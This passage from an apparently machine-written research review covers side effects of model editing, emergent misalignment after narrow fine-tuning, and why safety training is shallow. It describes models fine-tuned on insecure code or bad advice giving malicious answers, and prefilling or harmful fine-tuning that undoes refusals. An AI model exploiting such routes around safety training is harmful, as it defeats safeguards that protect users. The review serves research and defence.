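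ROME looked much more precise in its original tests, where the control questions were about other subjects. Here, some control questions cover other facts about the same subject, such as a player's nationality. As with negated sentences, the edited layer adds the same vector at the subject's name whatever text follows, whether it is about the player's club or nationality.

Huang and colleagues then related these ripples to three measures of a fact's neighbourhood: how close its key is to the keys of related facts, how strongly pretraining has linked the facts in the weights, and how densely the facts that should not change cluster. Unwanted changes were more common when the facts that should not change had keys close to the edited fact's key or formed a dense cluster. Wanted changes were more common when pretraining had linked the facts. They were also more common when the keys were moderately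 close, but could be less common when the keys were very close and the facts needed different new values.

Simple algebra suggests why very close keys might cause trouble. If one edited matrix Ŵ has to send keys k₁ and k₂ to values v₁ and v₂, then

Ŵ(k₁ − k₂) = v₁ − v₂

Two keys that are 0.1 apart and need values 2 apart require a matrix that stretches the difference 20-fold. Protecting a neighbouring fact also limits the edit. If the edit must have no effect on a key whose cosine similarity to the edited key k is d, only the part of k at right angles to the protected key can carry the change. Huang and colleagues show that the change in the edited fact's value can then be no longer than

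B‖k‖√(1 − d²)

where B is the most that the weight change may stretch any vector. At d = 0.8, protecting the neighbour lowers this limit by 40%.

The algebra shows what one matrix can do, but the evidence linking the three measures to actual ripples is correlational, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The edits they compared had different neighbourhoods but may also have differed in other ways, such as how often the subject appears in the training data. Their editing method accounts for key proximity and improved both kinds of result by at least 7%, which is modest support for proximity having a causal role. A direct test would be to make the same edit at layers where its key overlaps more or less with its neighbours' keys.

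### Predicting ripples before an edit

Ripples can also reach facts with no obvious connection to the edit. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, give the example of a political edit that alters an answer about music. Their method, CLaRE, tries to predict such effects from the unedited model. It takes the residual stream h at the last token of each fact's subject, at the deepest of the layers that causal tracing picks out as important for recall. The score for two facts is the cosine similarity

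CLaRE(i, j) = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

A high CLaRE score means the model represents two facts in similar directions, so an edit to one is more likely to disturb the other. The score is similar to the overlap between keys that determines how far a ROME edit spreads, but it can be calculated without details of the edit.

The researchers collected 11,427 facts and tested five editing methods on three models, using 1,000 pairs of facts per model. Each pair had an edited fact and a control fact. For each pair, they measured how much the edit changed the log-probability of the control fact's original answer, and how much it changed the whole list of token scores. The table gives the range of rank correlations between predicted and actual changes, where 1 is a perfect ranking. GradSim, an earlier method, compares the gradients of the two facts.

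| Change in the control fact | CLaRE | GradSim |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the original answer | 0.70–0.85 | 0.31–0.60 |
| All token scores | 0.80–0.92 | 0.39–0.69 |

CLaRE did better for every model and method. The correlations are probably higher than a developer would see in practice, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects. A random sample would probably contain many more facts that the edit barely affects. The log-probability result is the more useful of the two, since adding the same amount to every token score changes the scores but not the predictions. Neither measure shows whether an answer became wrong. CLaRE is therefore good for choosing which facts to check after an edit, but it does not predict what the model will say about them.

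### Thousands of edits

Small disturbances can add up. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the weights grow under three rules for making edits one after another. A simplified version with a single weight shows how the rules differ. In this version, every key is 1, every edit requires a correction of 1, and the original knowledge resists change with a strength of 9.

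A rule that ignores earlier edits adds 1/(1 + 9) to the weight each time. A rule that also protects earlier edits adds 1/(t + 9) at edit t. After t edits, a third rule has changed the weight by a total of t/(t + 9), the same as a single joint edit of all t facts.

| Rule | Total change after 100 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore earlier edits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Protect earlier edits | 2.4 | 7.0 |
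| Match one joint edit | 0.92 | 0.999 |

This is a worst case for the first two rules, because it assumes that each new edit requires the same correction no matter how far the weight has already moved. Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding limits for full matrices, where growth is at most linear, logarithmic and constant, respectively, under the three rules.

They then made 10,000 edits, one at a time. In Llama-3-8B, both MEMIT, which ignores earlier edits, and AlphaEdit, which protects them, failed after about 2,000. A version of MEMIT that follows the third rule kept working through all 10,000. The table gives this version's results for Qwen3-8B on Counterfact.

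| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| New answer to the edited prompt | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| New answer to a rewording | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Original answer kept on prompts outside the edit | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The third rule prevents collapse but does not keep the edits local. The model kept its general abilities, but it changed about nine in ten of the answers that the edits should have left alone, and most of these changes came within the first 1,000 edits. Counterfact's control prompts are a hard test because they concern subjects similar to the edited ones. On ZsRE, the model kept 37.2% of its original answers after 10,000 edits.

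*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) addresses this by changing the training loss. Ordinary fine-tuning can make the new answer more likely by lowering the probability of all the alternatives, which may also change their relative probabilities. KLOD stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85%, and it penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the other tokens. After 3,000 Counterfact edits to Llama-3-8B, 99.7% of KLOD's edits had succeeded and the model kept 44.8% of the control answers, compared with 1.9% for a similar fine-tuning method without these constraints and 15.8% for AlphaEdit. The model's average score on general tasks fell from 62.1 to 60.8 with KLOD and to 25.5 with AlphaEdit.

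However, KLOD gave the new answer to 47.4% of rewordings, compared with 55.8% for the unconstrained method. KLOD trained on all 3,000 edits together over several passes, while AlphaEdit received them in batches of 100. The result therefore shows that the choice of loss can reduce side effects, but not that KLOD would do as well with edits that arrive one by one.

Other recent work tries to keep edits from interfering with each other. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts, and gives examples of successful edits after 20,000 sequential edits, when rival methods had often lost early edits or produced garbled text. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) traces the success of several methods to a shared normalisation step, which limits the size of successive updates and makes them tend towards right angles to each other. Performance collapses immediately if this step is removed.

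### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can change behaviour far outside it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate depended heavily on the questions, with 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48.

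In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer of the base model. They ranked its 2.1 million features by how much more active each became after the harmful training, then added or subtracted the directions of the top-ranked features.

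They found ten features with strong effects on misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, which they call the toxic persona feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes features that became less active after fine-tuning. Strengthening one that resembles ChatGPT's usual explanatory tone brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model without making the answers incoherent.

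An autoencoder trained on the base model can find only features that the base model already has, so the search could not have detected a new mechanism. The steering results are better evidence that harmful training uses an existing mechanism, because steering along the same direction also makes the original model misbehave. However, in the open models that *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examines, most of the 200 features with the largest changes concerned things other than personas, such as the structure of a conversation. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation rose in every model, while those for refusal and empathy fell.

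Nadaf identified the persona directions before any harmful training, rather than searching for them afterwards. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and used the differences between its activations to define a small subspace. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

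This is good evidence that the persona directions help cause the broad misbehaviour. But the intervention also stopped the model from giving the bad advice in its training data, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0. The two behaviours may be inseparable if giving reckless advice on one subject is part of playing a reckless character.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

After training, the same subspace matters less. Removing it from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also subtracted the persona component from the weight change, with no useful effect. That component made up 0.3% of the change, so directions that control behaviour in the activations were a poor guide to which weights to edit.

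Blocking chosen features during training can fail too. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) found that misalignment returned under longer training, even with every layer above the blocked one frozen. It came through other directions in the blocked layer, and blocking more of them reduced it further, so the features found in a first search are not the only route to misalignment.

Further fine-tuning seems to work better. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. As with other recovery tests, such a quick recovery suggests that the earlier good behaviour was still latent in the model. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similar near-instant recovery was largely due to differences in response length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could push models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. Other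 studies of rapid realignment need the same control.

The content of the new training may matter as well. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied models trained on each of three harmful datasets, all of which made the models worse at recognising their own writing. Training the models to recognise their own writing realigned them in all three cases. Training on another task helped only where the harmful data had made the model worse at that task. This pattern is worth testing, but three datasets are too few to establish a mechanism.

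Steering can partly reverse the effects of fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Adding an honesty direction taken from the original model reduced this to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method, and raised scores on an honesty test above the original model's. The original direction still worked after fine-tuning, but this doesn't rule out some shift in the model's own honesty direction.

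It is unclear how general the phenomenon is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of performance on the intended task. Nadaf and others produced it in much smaller models by training them on bad advice. But when Nadaf used the original code datasets, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for the security-course version. In the original result, insecure code had led to more misaligned answers than the security-course version.

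### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning also changes how a model processes text that has nothing to do with the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measures this with the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations,

δⱼ = average over texts of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base)]

where j is one of the first five token positions. The average runs over 10,000 ordinary texts. If fine-tuning affected only relevant prompts, δⱼ would be close to zero. In fact, it often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on risky financial advice, translating δⱼ into tokens gave words such as "stocks" and "investments", and adding δⱼ to the activations made the model write about high-return investing when the prompt asked for a joke.

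The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some with emergent misalignment. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

To test whether the bias has any effect, the researchers removed it from the activations. The models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, so the bias was part of what they had learned. They also became better at predicting unrelated text. The bias acts rather like an added constant, which affects every input whether or not the input is relevant.

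Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the bias, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended lesson less well. This suggests that the bias is a form of overfitting, since nothing in a dataset of only financial advice teaches the model to limit what it learns to finance. Some internal changes found in studies of emergent misalignment may therefore come from narrow data, and may not appear in models trained on broad mixtures.

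### Three repairs for one flaw

These studies differ in their models and goals, so they can't show which kind of intervention has the fewest side effects. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026), in *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, compared three interventions on the same flaw. The model, OmniLearned, classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions. It normally accepted 80% of jets from W bosons, a type of heavy particle. Adding one photon with a thousandth of the jet's momentum cut this to 54%, though it should make almost no difference.

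The flaw came from the training data. One dataset lacked very low-energy neutral particles and another included them, so the model had learned to use such a particle as a sign of which dataset a jet came from. The researchers traced most of the response to three attention heads and tried these repairs on the smallest version of the model:

- Fine-tuning penalised the response to added particles and rewarded the model for keeping its other responses.
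- With sparse autoencoders, the researchers found the direction that each of the three heads used to detect the particles, and removed it from the weights that control the head's attention.
- AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 inspected the weights and rewrote them without gradients, using up to 50 queries to an evaluation tool.

The table's third column shows how strongly the model still responded to physically meaningful changes in a jet. The ideal value is 1. For the last column, the researchers trained a new component on top of each model to predict a jet's mass, then measured how much adding a photon changed the prediction.

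| Repair | Remaining response to added particles | Response to meaningful changes | Parameters changed | Shift in predicted mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10.6 GeV |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 0.90 | 63,240 | 5.0 GeV |
| Autoencoder-guided edit | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1,533 | 1.1 GeV |
| AI agents | 0.05 | 1.01 | 10,122 | 1.1 GeV |

All three restored the acceptance rate to 78 or 79% and barely affected accuracy on ordinary jets. The edit that changed the fewest parameters did the most damage to useful responses, so changing fewer parameters does not necessarily make an edit more precise. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the flaw in the classifier's outputs but left about half of it in the mass predictions, which suggests that it repaired the output more fully than the underlying representation.

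The agents did best overall, but they could look up the correct output for any jet. When they had only a description of the flaw, the remaining response rose from 0.05 to 0.14. The remaining error also varied between runs by up to a factor of three. The autoencoder-guided edit worked less well on larger models, leaving responses of 0.35 and 0.58, because the computation was spread across more heads.

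Most of the agents' repairs left the three heads largely unchanged and added a small detector in an earlier layer, which hid the low-energy particles from later attention. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues argue that the agents repaired the cause and not just the symptom, because even a newly trained component no longer showed the flaw. This is true of the representation that all the components share, but the original heads could probably still respond to the particles if someone disabled the detector, much as a safety wrapper leaves the old capability in place. The repair with the fewest side effects in this comparison worked mainly by adding a mechanism.

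### Training models with separable mechanisms

A selective change may be easier if pretraining has already kept mechanisms separate. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) tested this in two-layer transformers. The models had to copy either the first or the last token of a string, working out which from examples in the prompt. A balanced curriculum mixed the two tasks equally throughout, while an imbalanced one began with 90% of one task and gradually moved to an equal mix.

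All 100 models trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned to do both tasks on new strings, but only 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced curriculum did. The researchers then trained the successful models to refuse one task and keep doing the other. Models from the balanced curriculum often refused both tasks, especially early in this training, while those from the imbalanced curriculum rarely refused the wrong one.

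The balanced and imbalanced models also differed in internal structure. Disabling the second layer's attention in the balanced models cut accuracy to 51.9% on one task and 42.9% on the other. In the imbalanced models, it cut accuracy to 2.1% on one task and left the other at 99.1%. After refusal training, each model refused using largely the same components it had used to do the tasks, which explains why refusal spread when the tasks shared a pathway.

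The curriculum might also have affected selectivity in some other way. But Bruijns and colleagues report that separation and selective refusal went together across many training settings, including rare ones where a balanced curriculum also produced separate pathways. That supports the role of separation itself, although an experiment that changed only the separation would be stronger evidence. The results show that separate mechanisms make selective change easier in very small models. Separation may not be essential, though, since the mistaken refusals were worst early in training. The results also don't show that a curriculum could separate the thousands of overlapping skills in a large language model.

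### A local change to the wrong unit

For single facts, CLaRE predicts the size of an edit's side effects fairly well before the edit is made. These side effects therefore don't refute the idea of a local mechanism change, as they would if no description of the network could predict them. The edit is local in that it alters only a few matrices, but those matrices are also used for many other facts with overlapping representations, so it is a mistake to treat one fact as having its own mechanism.

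Emergent misalignment looks similar. Training a model to write insecure code can also make it give bad advice about money. This is to be expected if the variable that training changes is closer to "plays a reckless character" than to "writes insecure code", because the character affects answers on every subject.

The right unit to edit can also be smaller than a single neuron. Setting an MLP neuron's activation to zero removes everything the neuron contributes, including what other tasks need. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the neuron's value vector to lower one token's score while changing other tokens' scores as little as possible. They used this to reduce OLMo-7B's recitation of 634 memorised passages. With at most five adjustments per passage, 24.5% of the passages were still recoverable,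 compared with 32.0% for the closest earlier method. The new vector applies whenever the neuron is active, so the edit can still change other text.

Researchers have to identify the unit before they see the side effects, or their reasoning is circular. Nadaf did this with the persona subspace, and Baser and colleagues did it with overlap between facts. Both predicted a good deal about the side effects, but neither gave developers something to change in isolation. Removing the persona subspace also removed the narrow behaviour, and a high overlap score predicts damage without preventing it.

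The evidence from single edits and narrow fine-tuning mostly suggests that researchers chose the wrong unit to edit, but the effects of long sequences of edits are harder to explain this way. A developer who wants to correct 10,000 separate facts can't replace them with one larger unit, and even the update rule that prevented collapse changed most of the neighbouring answers. When thousands of edits change the same few matrices, it is wrong to assume that each edit leaves the others intact.

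## Why is alignment training often shallow?

Researchers call alignment training "shallow" when it changes only the first few tokens of a response, when it changes only the part of the network nearest the output, or when it is easy to undo. Evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for the others.

| "Shallow" refers to | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Token position | How far the trained model's predictions differ from the original model's at each point in a response |
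| Place in the network | How much of the weight change, or of its effect, lies near the output |
| Ease of reversal | How easily a recovery test brings back the old behaviour |

A change can be shallow in position without being shallow in the network, or the reverse, because all token positions share the same weights. Lowering one token's score in the unembedding step alters only the end of the network, but it affects every position of every response. Retraining the early layers to recognise harmful requests could alter much of the network and still affect only the first words of the reply. How easily a change can be reversed is separate from both kinds of depth. When DPO made GPT-2 less toxic, it spread small changes over many layers, yet strengthening seven neurons was enough to bring the toxicity back.

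### The first few tokens

The finding about token position comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. They then fed these answers to the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and compared the two versions' predictions at each position k with the KL divergence

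Dₖ = Σ p_chat(v) log[ p_chat(v) / p_base(v) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities are conditioned on the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. Dₖ is 0 if the two models assign the same probability to every token. Dₖ was much higher at the first few positions than at later ones, so training had done far more to stop the models from starting a harmful answer than from continuing one.

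Blocking the start is enough to make harmful answers rare, because

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Suppose these factors are 0.5 and 0.4 in the base model, so the answer has probability 0.2. Training that cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged reduces the probability to 0.0004. But if something other than the model supplies the first token, the probability of the rest is still 0.4. Llama-2-7B-Chat behaved much like this. It gave no harmful answers when it started its own replies, but when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the response was harmful 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens supplied, 57.0% of the time.

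The researchers also ran the opposite test on base models. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they started its replies with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach it to start one.

The KL measurements, like other comparisons of base and chat models, can't separate the effects of safety training from those of instruction tuning. A fine-tuning experiment gives more direct evidence that the opening tokens matter. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a loss that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens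 only weakly. The rate then rose to 4.6%. With the same loss, models fine-tuned on harmless tasks performed almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, so the constraint did not simply prevent learning.

### Why later tokens might teach the model less

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation based on the size of the training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the training response. The gradient of this loss with respect to that token's logit is

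p − 1

If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.2, the gradient has size 0.8. Once the refusal is under way, the base model may give the next token a probability of 0.99, and the gradient shrinks to 0.01. The gradient is then 80 times as large at the first token as at the later one.

Their theorem assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of how a response continues. For any small number ε, there must be a position after which the model always gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε. They call this autoregressive consistency, and they assume it for harmful responses as well as for refusals. When a model is nearly certain, small changes to its logits barely move its probabilities. If the logits change, the probabilities respond through a matrix A whose entries depend only on the current probabilities, and

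(size of A)² ≤ 1 − p² < 2ε

If C is the most that the logits can respond to a change in the weights, the gradient of the late predictions with respect to the weights is smaller than

C√(2ε)

This covers the first training step. Each step can make the model slightly less certain, so the theorem tracks how ε grows. For an update of length s,

new ε = ε + C√(2ε) s + Bs²/2

where B limits how quickly the gradient itself changes. If the updates are short enough in total, ε stays small and the late predictions stay close to the base model's. The argument also covers DPO, because its gradient is a combination of the same token-by-token terms.

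The theorem doesn't fully support the explanation, because it limits the change at late positions but doesn't show that the change at early positions is large. That limit comes partly from the condition on total update length, since a short enough run of training leaves any prediction nearly unchanged. A response also has many more late tokens than early ones, so their small gradients can add up. Five opening tokens with p = 0.2 contribute gradients of total size 5 × 0.8 = 4. Three hundred later tokens with p = 0.99 contribute 300 × 0.01 = 3, which is nearly as much if they all push the weights the same way.

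### The measured probabilities are nearer 0.5

Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful response. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5.

At p = 0.5 the theorem is uninformative, because the factor √(2ε) is then 1 and the size of A is below 1 for any set of probabilities. The gradient on the correct token's logit is still 0.5, which is five eighths of its size at p = 0.2. The average gradient is also 0.5 when the average p of 0.5 comes from a mixture of very likely and very unlikely tokens, because the average of 1 − p is always 1 minus the average of p.

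Lyu and colleagues accept that the measurements support only a softer version of the assumption. They point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, because many wordings can continue the same response. This suggests a way to repair the explanation. Suppose a refusal has reached "I cannot help with this", and the model's next-token probabilities are as follows.

| Next token | Probability | Push on its logit if the training response says "request" |
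|---|---|---|
| "request" | 0.50 | up by 0.50 |
| "question" | 0.49 | down by 0.49 |
| Anything that turns towards compliance | 0.01 | down by 0.01 |

The gradient is large, but nearly all of it shifts probability between two ways of refusing. Training on later tokens might therefore teach the model a lot about wording and almost nothing about safety. To test this, researchers would need to add up the probabilities of all the continuations that keep refusing and check whether the total is close to 1. The existing theorem is about exact tokens, so it doesn't answer this question.

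Qi and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the training data rarely cover the relevant situations. People who write example refusals don't write half of a harmful answer first. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so the reward almost never penalises it for continuing one. The loss then has no term for the middle of a harmful answer, so the base model's confidence there makes no difference. This explanation fits supervised fine-tuning on refusals well. It fits DPO less well, because the rejected responses are often complete harmful answers, so the base model's confidence could matter more.

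### Does the gradient fade with position?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that a later position weakens a token's training signal for two reasons. First, a late token depends on a longer context, which dilutes its gradient. Second, an early token influences every later prediction, so the computation at early positions receives gradients from many loss terms, while a late token contributes only its own.

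The first reason is doubtful for a transformer. Every position passes through the same number of layers, and attention can reach any earlier token in one step. In supervised training the earlier tokens are fixed text, so the gradient for token 200 doesn't have to pass back through 199 predictions. The second reason is sounder, since activations at early positions do feed into later predictions. But the resulting gradients update weights that all positions share, so it isn't clear why they would leave later predictions unchanged.

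Bach and colleagues define the gradient's size at position t as the size of

∂ log P(token t, given everything before it) / ∂(weights)

This covers only the loss term for token t, so it would miss the effect described in their second reason. Their main evidence is also indirect. They report that the KL divergence between Llama-3.1-8B and its aligned version fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 later, which shows that alignment changed the model's predictions more at early positions but doesn't explain why.

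They also counted "base-favored" tokens, which are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model. After harmful requests with a harmful opening, there were about 45 at early positions and 35 at later ones. They interpreted the base-favored tokens late in a response as signs of unfinished training. But the count was highest at the start, where training had changed the predictions most, so a high count can't simply mean too little training. The count also fell on harmless requests, from about 30 to 25, so some of the decline is unrelated to safety. The comparison was between Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned version of the earlier Llama 3, so the counts reflect differences between the releases as well as the effect of alignment.

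In one attack, researchers supplied the first four tokens of the model's reply. Penalising the tokens that the base model preferred, as the trained model wrote, cut the attack's success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. The differences between the two models' predictions therefore matter for safety. The result doesn't help to explain what caused those differences, because pushing a model away from the base model's preferences at every position should help regardless of what made the original training uneven.

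Qi and colleagues measured gradients by token position while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers. The first few tokens had the largest gradients, but also the highest losses. Their gradients could be larger because surprise determines the gradient, as Lyu and colleagues hold, or because the tokens came earlier. Comparing the gradients of equally surprising tokens at different positions would distinguish these explanations.

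### Changes at the output end

The clearest measurement of a change near the output comes from a study of tutoring rather than safety. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to plan lessons of five activities, with five teaching choices in each. Their metric scored each activity separately against a fixed description of the learner, so the highest-scoring plan made the same five choices in every activity. The fine-tuned model produced such plans in every case tested. The metric rose, but trained educators' ratings of the plans fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5.

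The researchers then measured where the weights had changed, using the sum of squared changes. Most of the change was in the output projection, which performs the unembedding. They also trained four versions on targets that corrected only one of the five choices and left the others as varied as before. A fixed preference for certain tokens could not satisfy these targets.

| Training targets | Share of the change in the output projection |
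|---|---|
| The best-scoring choices, repeated | 75–93% |
| One choice corrected, the rest left varied (three versions) | 66–80% |
| One choice corrected, the rest left varied (engagement mode) | 41% |

They conclude that training changes only the readout when that is enough to fit the data, and reaches further into the network when it is not. The model's outputs are consistent with this. Of the 750 descriptions it wrote to explain its choices, 748 were copied word for word from a bank of 100 phrases in the training data. For one type of choice, it chose the same option for all 200 learners in a new set of cases.

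The evidence for the general rule is weaker. The first two ranges in the table overlap, so much of the contrast depends on a single version with 41%, and the researchers trained each version only once. All the training used LoRA on one model. The share of the weight change also doesn't measure the share of the effect, since a small change in an early layer can alter everything after it. Copying only the new output projection into the original model would show how much of the behaviour comes from that projection.

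Safety training doesn't seem to follow this pattern in general. DPO made GPT-2 less toxic mostly through earlier layers, and in the instruction-tuned models that Zhou tested, the late layers depended heavily on the trained early ones. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution that the idea that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its representations is a hypothesis about particular models and interventions. There is good evidence for wrappers in the small models where researchers found them, but it doesn't justify assuming that every safety-trained model is its base model with a filter added.

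### Teaching a model to stop partway through

A refusal late in a response should be hard to teach if gradients fade with position, but easy if shallow alignment comes from missing data or a confident base model, provided the training examples put an unexpected refusal there. Qi and colleagues made such examples by taking a harmful request, adding up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and continuing with a refusal. The base model assigns low probability to a refusal at that point, so the refusal's gradient should be large.

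They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 of these examples, mixing in ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour. The KL divergence from the base model rose at token positions well beyond the first few. When the model was given five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Since 256 examples were enough, late positions are probably not inherently hard to train.

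The protection weakens when harmful openings are much longer than those used in training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models trained this way longer harmful openings, and at 500 tokens the models refused only about 40% of the time. This fits the missing-data explanation, since the models had seen recoveries after at most 100 tokens.

Fine-tuning can still undo safety training that reaches late tokens. Qi and colleagues found that a model trained this way kept its safety training better than the original model did when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break it.

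### Pressing harder with DPO

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) extended safety training's effect to later tokens without writing any recovery examples. They sorted ordinary preference pairs from easy to hard, judging a pair easy if the model's own answer resembled the safe response more than the unsafe one. They divided the pairs into three stages and ran DPO on each in turn, using the model from the end of one stage as the reference model for the next. Within each stage, they introduced harder pairs gradually.

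They measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe response:

δ(t) = log P_before(token t) − log P_after(token t)

Averaged over three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, mean suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. This means that standard DPO divided a typical token's probability by about 27, and the staged version divided it by about 8,100. So even standard DPO had a substantial effect well past the opening.

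Suppression over the whole response roughly tripled, while suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose 2.7-fold. The staged method therefore strengthened suppression by about the same factor at all positions, and did not shift it towards later ones. This still helped against attacks that supply a harmful opening, whose success rate fell from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3-8B and by 12 to 19 percentage points for the other two models.

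The DPO loss suggests why the stages might add pressure. Let m be how much further the model has moved towards the preferred response than the reference copy has, measured in log-probability. Each pair's gradient is then multiplied by

1 − σ(βm)

This factor is 0.5 at the start, when m = 0. With β = 0.1, as in these experiments, it falls to about 0.05 by the time m reaches 30, so a pair the model has already learned hardly affects it. Replacing the reference copy with the current model resets m to 0 and the factor to 0.5. This reset can't explain the whole improvement, because a version with gradually harder pairs and a fixed reference still cut harmful responses to new kinds of request by 9.7 points, compared with 13.6 for the full method.

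None of the accounts above identifies this kind of training in advance. The result is at least compatible with the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, which guarantees that late predictions stay near the base model's only while the total update is short. Kumar and colleagues trained only the query and value matrices in the attention layers, so standard DPO's weaker suppression of late tokens doesn't require a change to the output projection.

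### Models can still recognise harm late in a response

Zhang and colleagues found good evidence that a model that continues a harmful answer still detects the harm but doesn't act on it. Chat models receive each conversation with markers that show where the assistant's turn begins. When the researchers inserted these markers partway through a harmful answer, well-aligned models often broke off and refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time when supplied with 100 tokens of a harmful answer, but more than 95% of the time when the markers were inserted, even after 500 tokens.

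Inserting the markers leaves the weights unchanged, so the ability to refuse must already have been in the model, tied to the start of a turn. Linear readouts support this. Readouts from the hidden states at the inserted markers separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy across many model families, while readouts from the last token of the answer were much less accurate. A system that used a marker readout to halt the response stopped nearly all harmful answers, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens.

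The model still computes something close to "this text is harmful", but in the middle of a turn this has little effect on which token it picks next. For a weakly aligned model from DeepSeek, the readout worked almost perfectly, but the markers alone often failed to produce a refusal. That model had the information, but training had not firmly connected it to refusing, even at the start of a turn.

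### Practising throughout pretraining

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to build that connection from the beginning. They split their pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small safety classifier to add a short verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. They ended the text after any unsafe verdict so the model would learn to stop there. They pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and then used responses with the same kind of verdicts to teach it to follow instructions.

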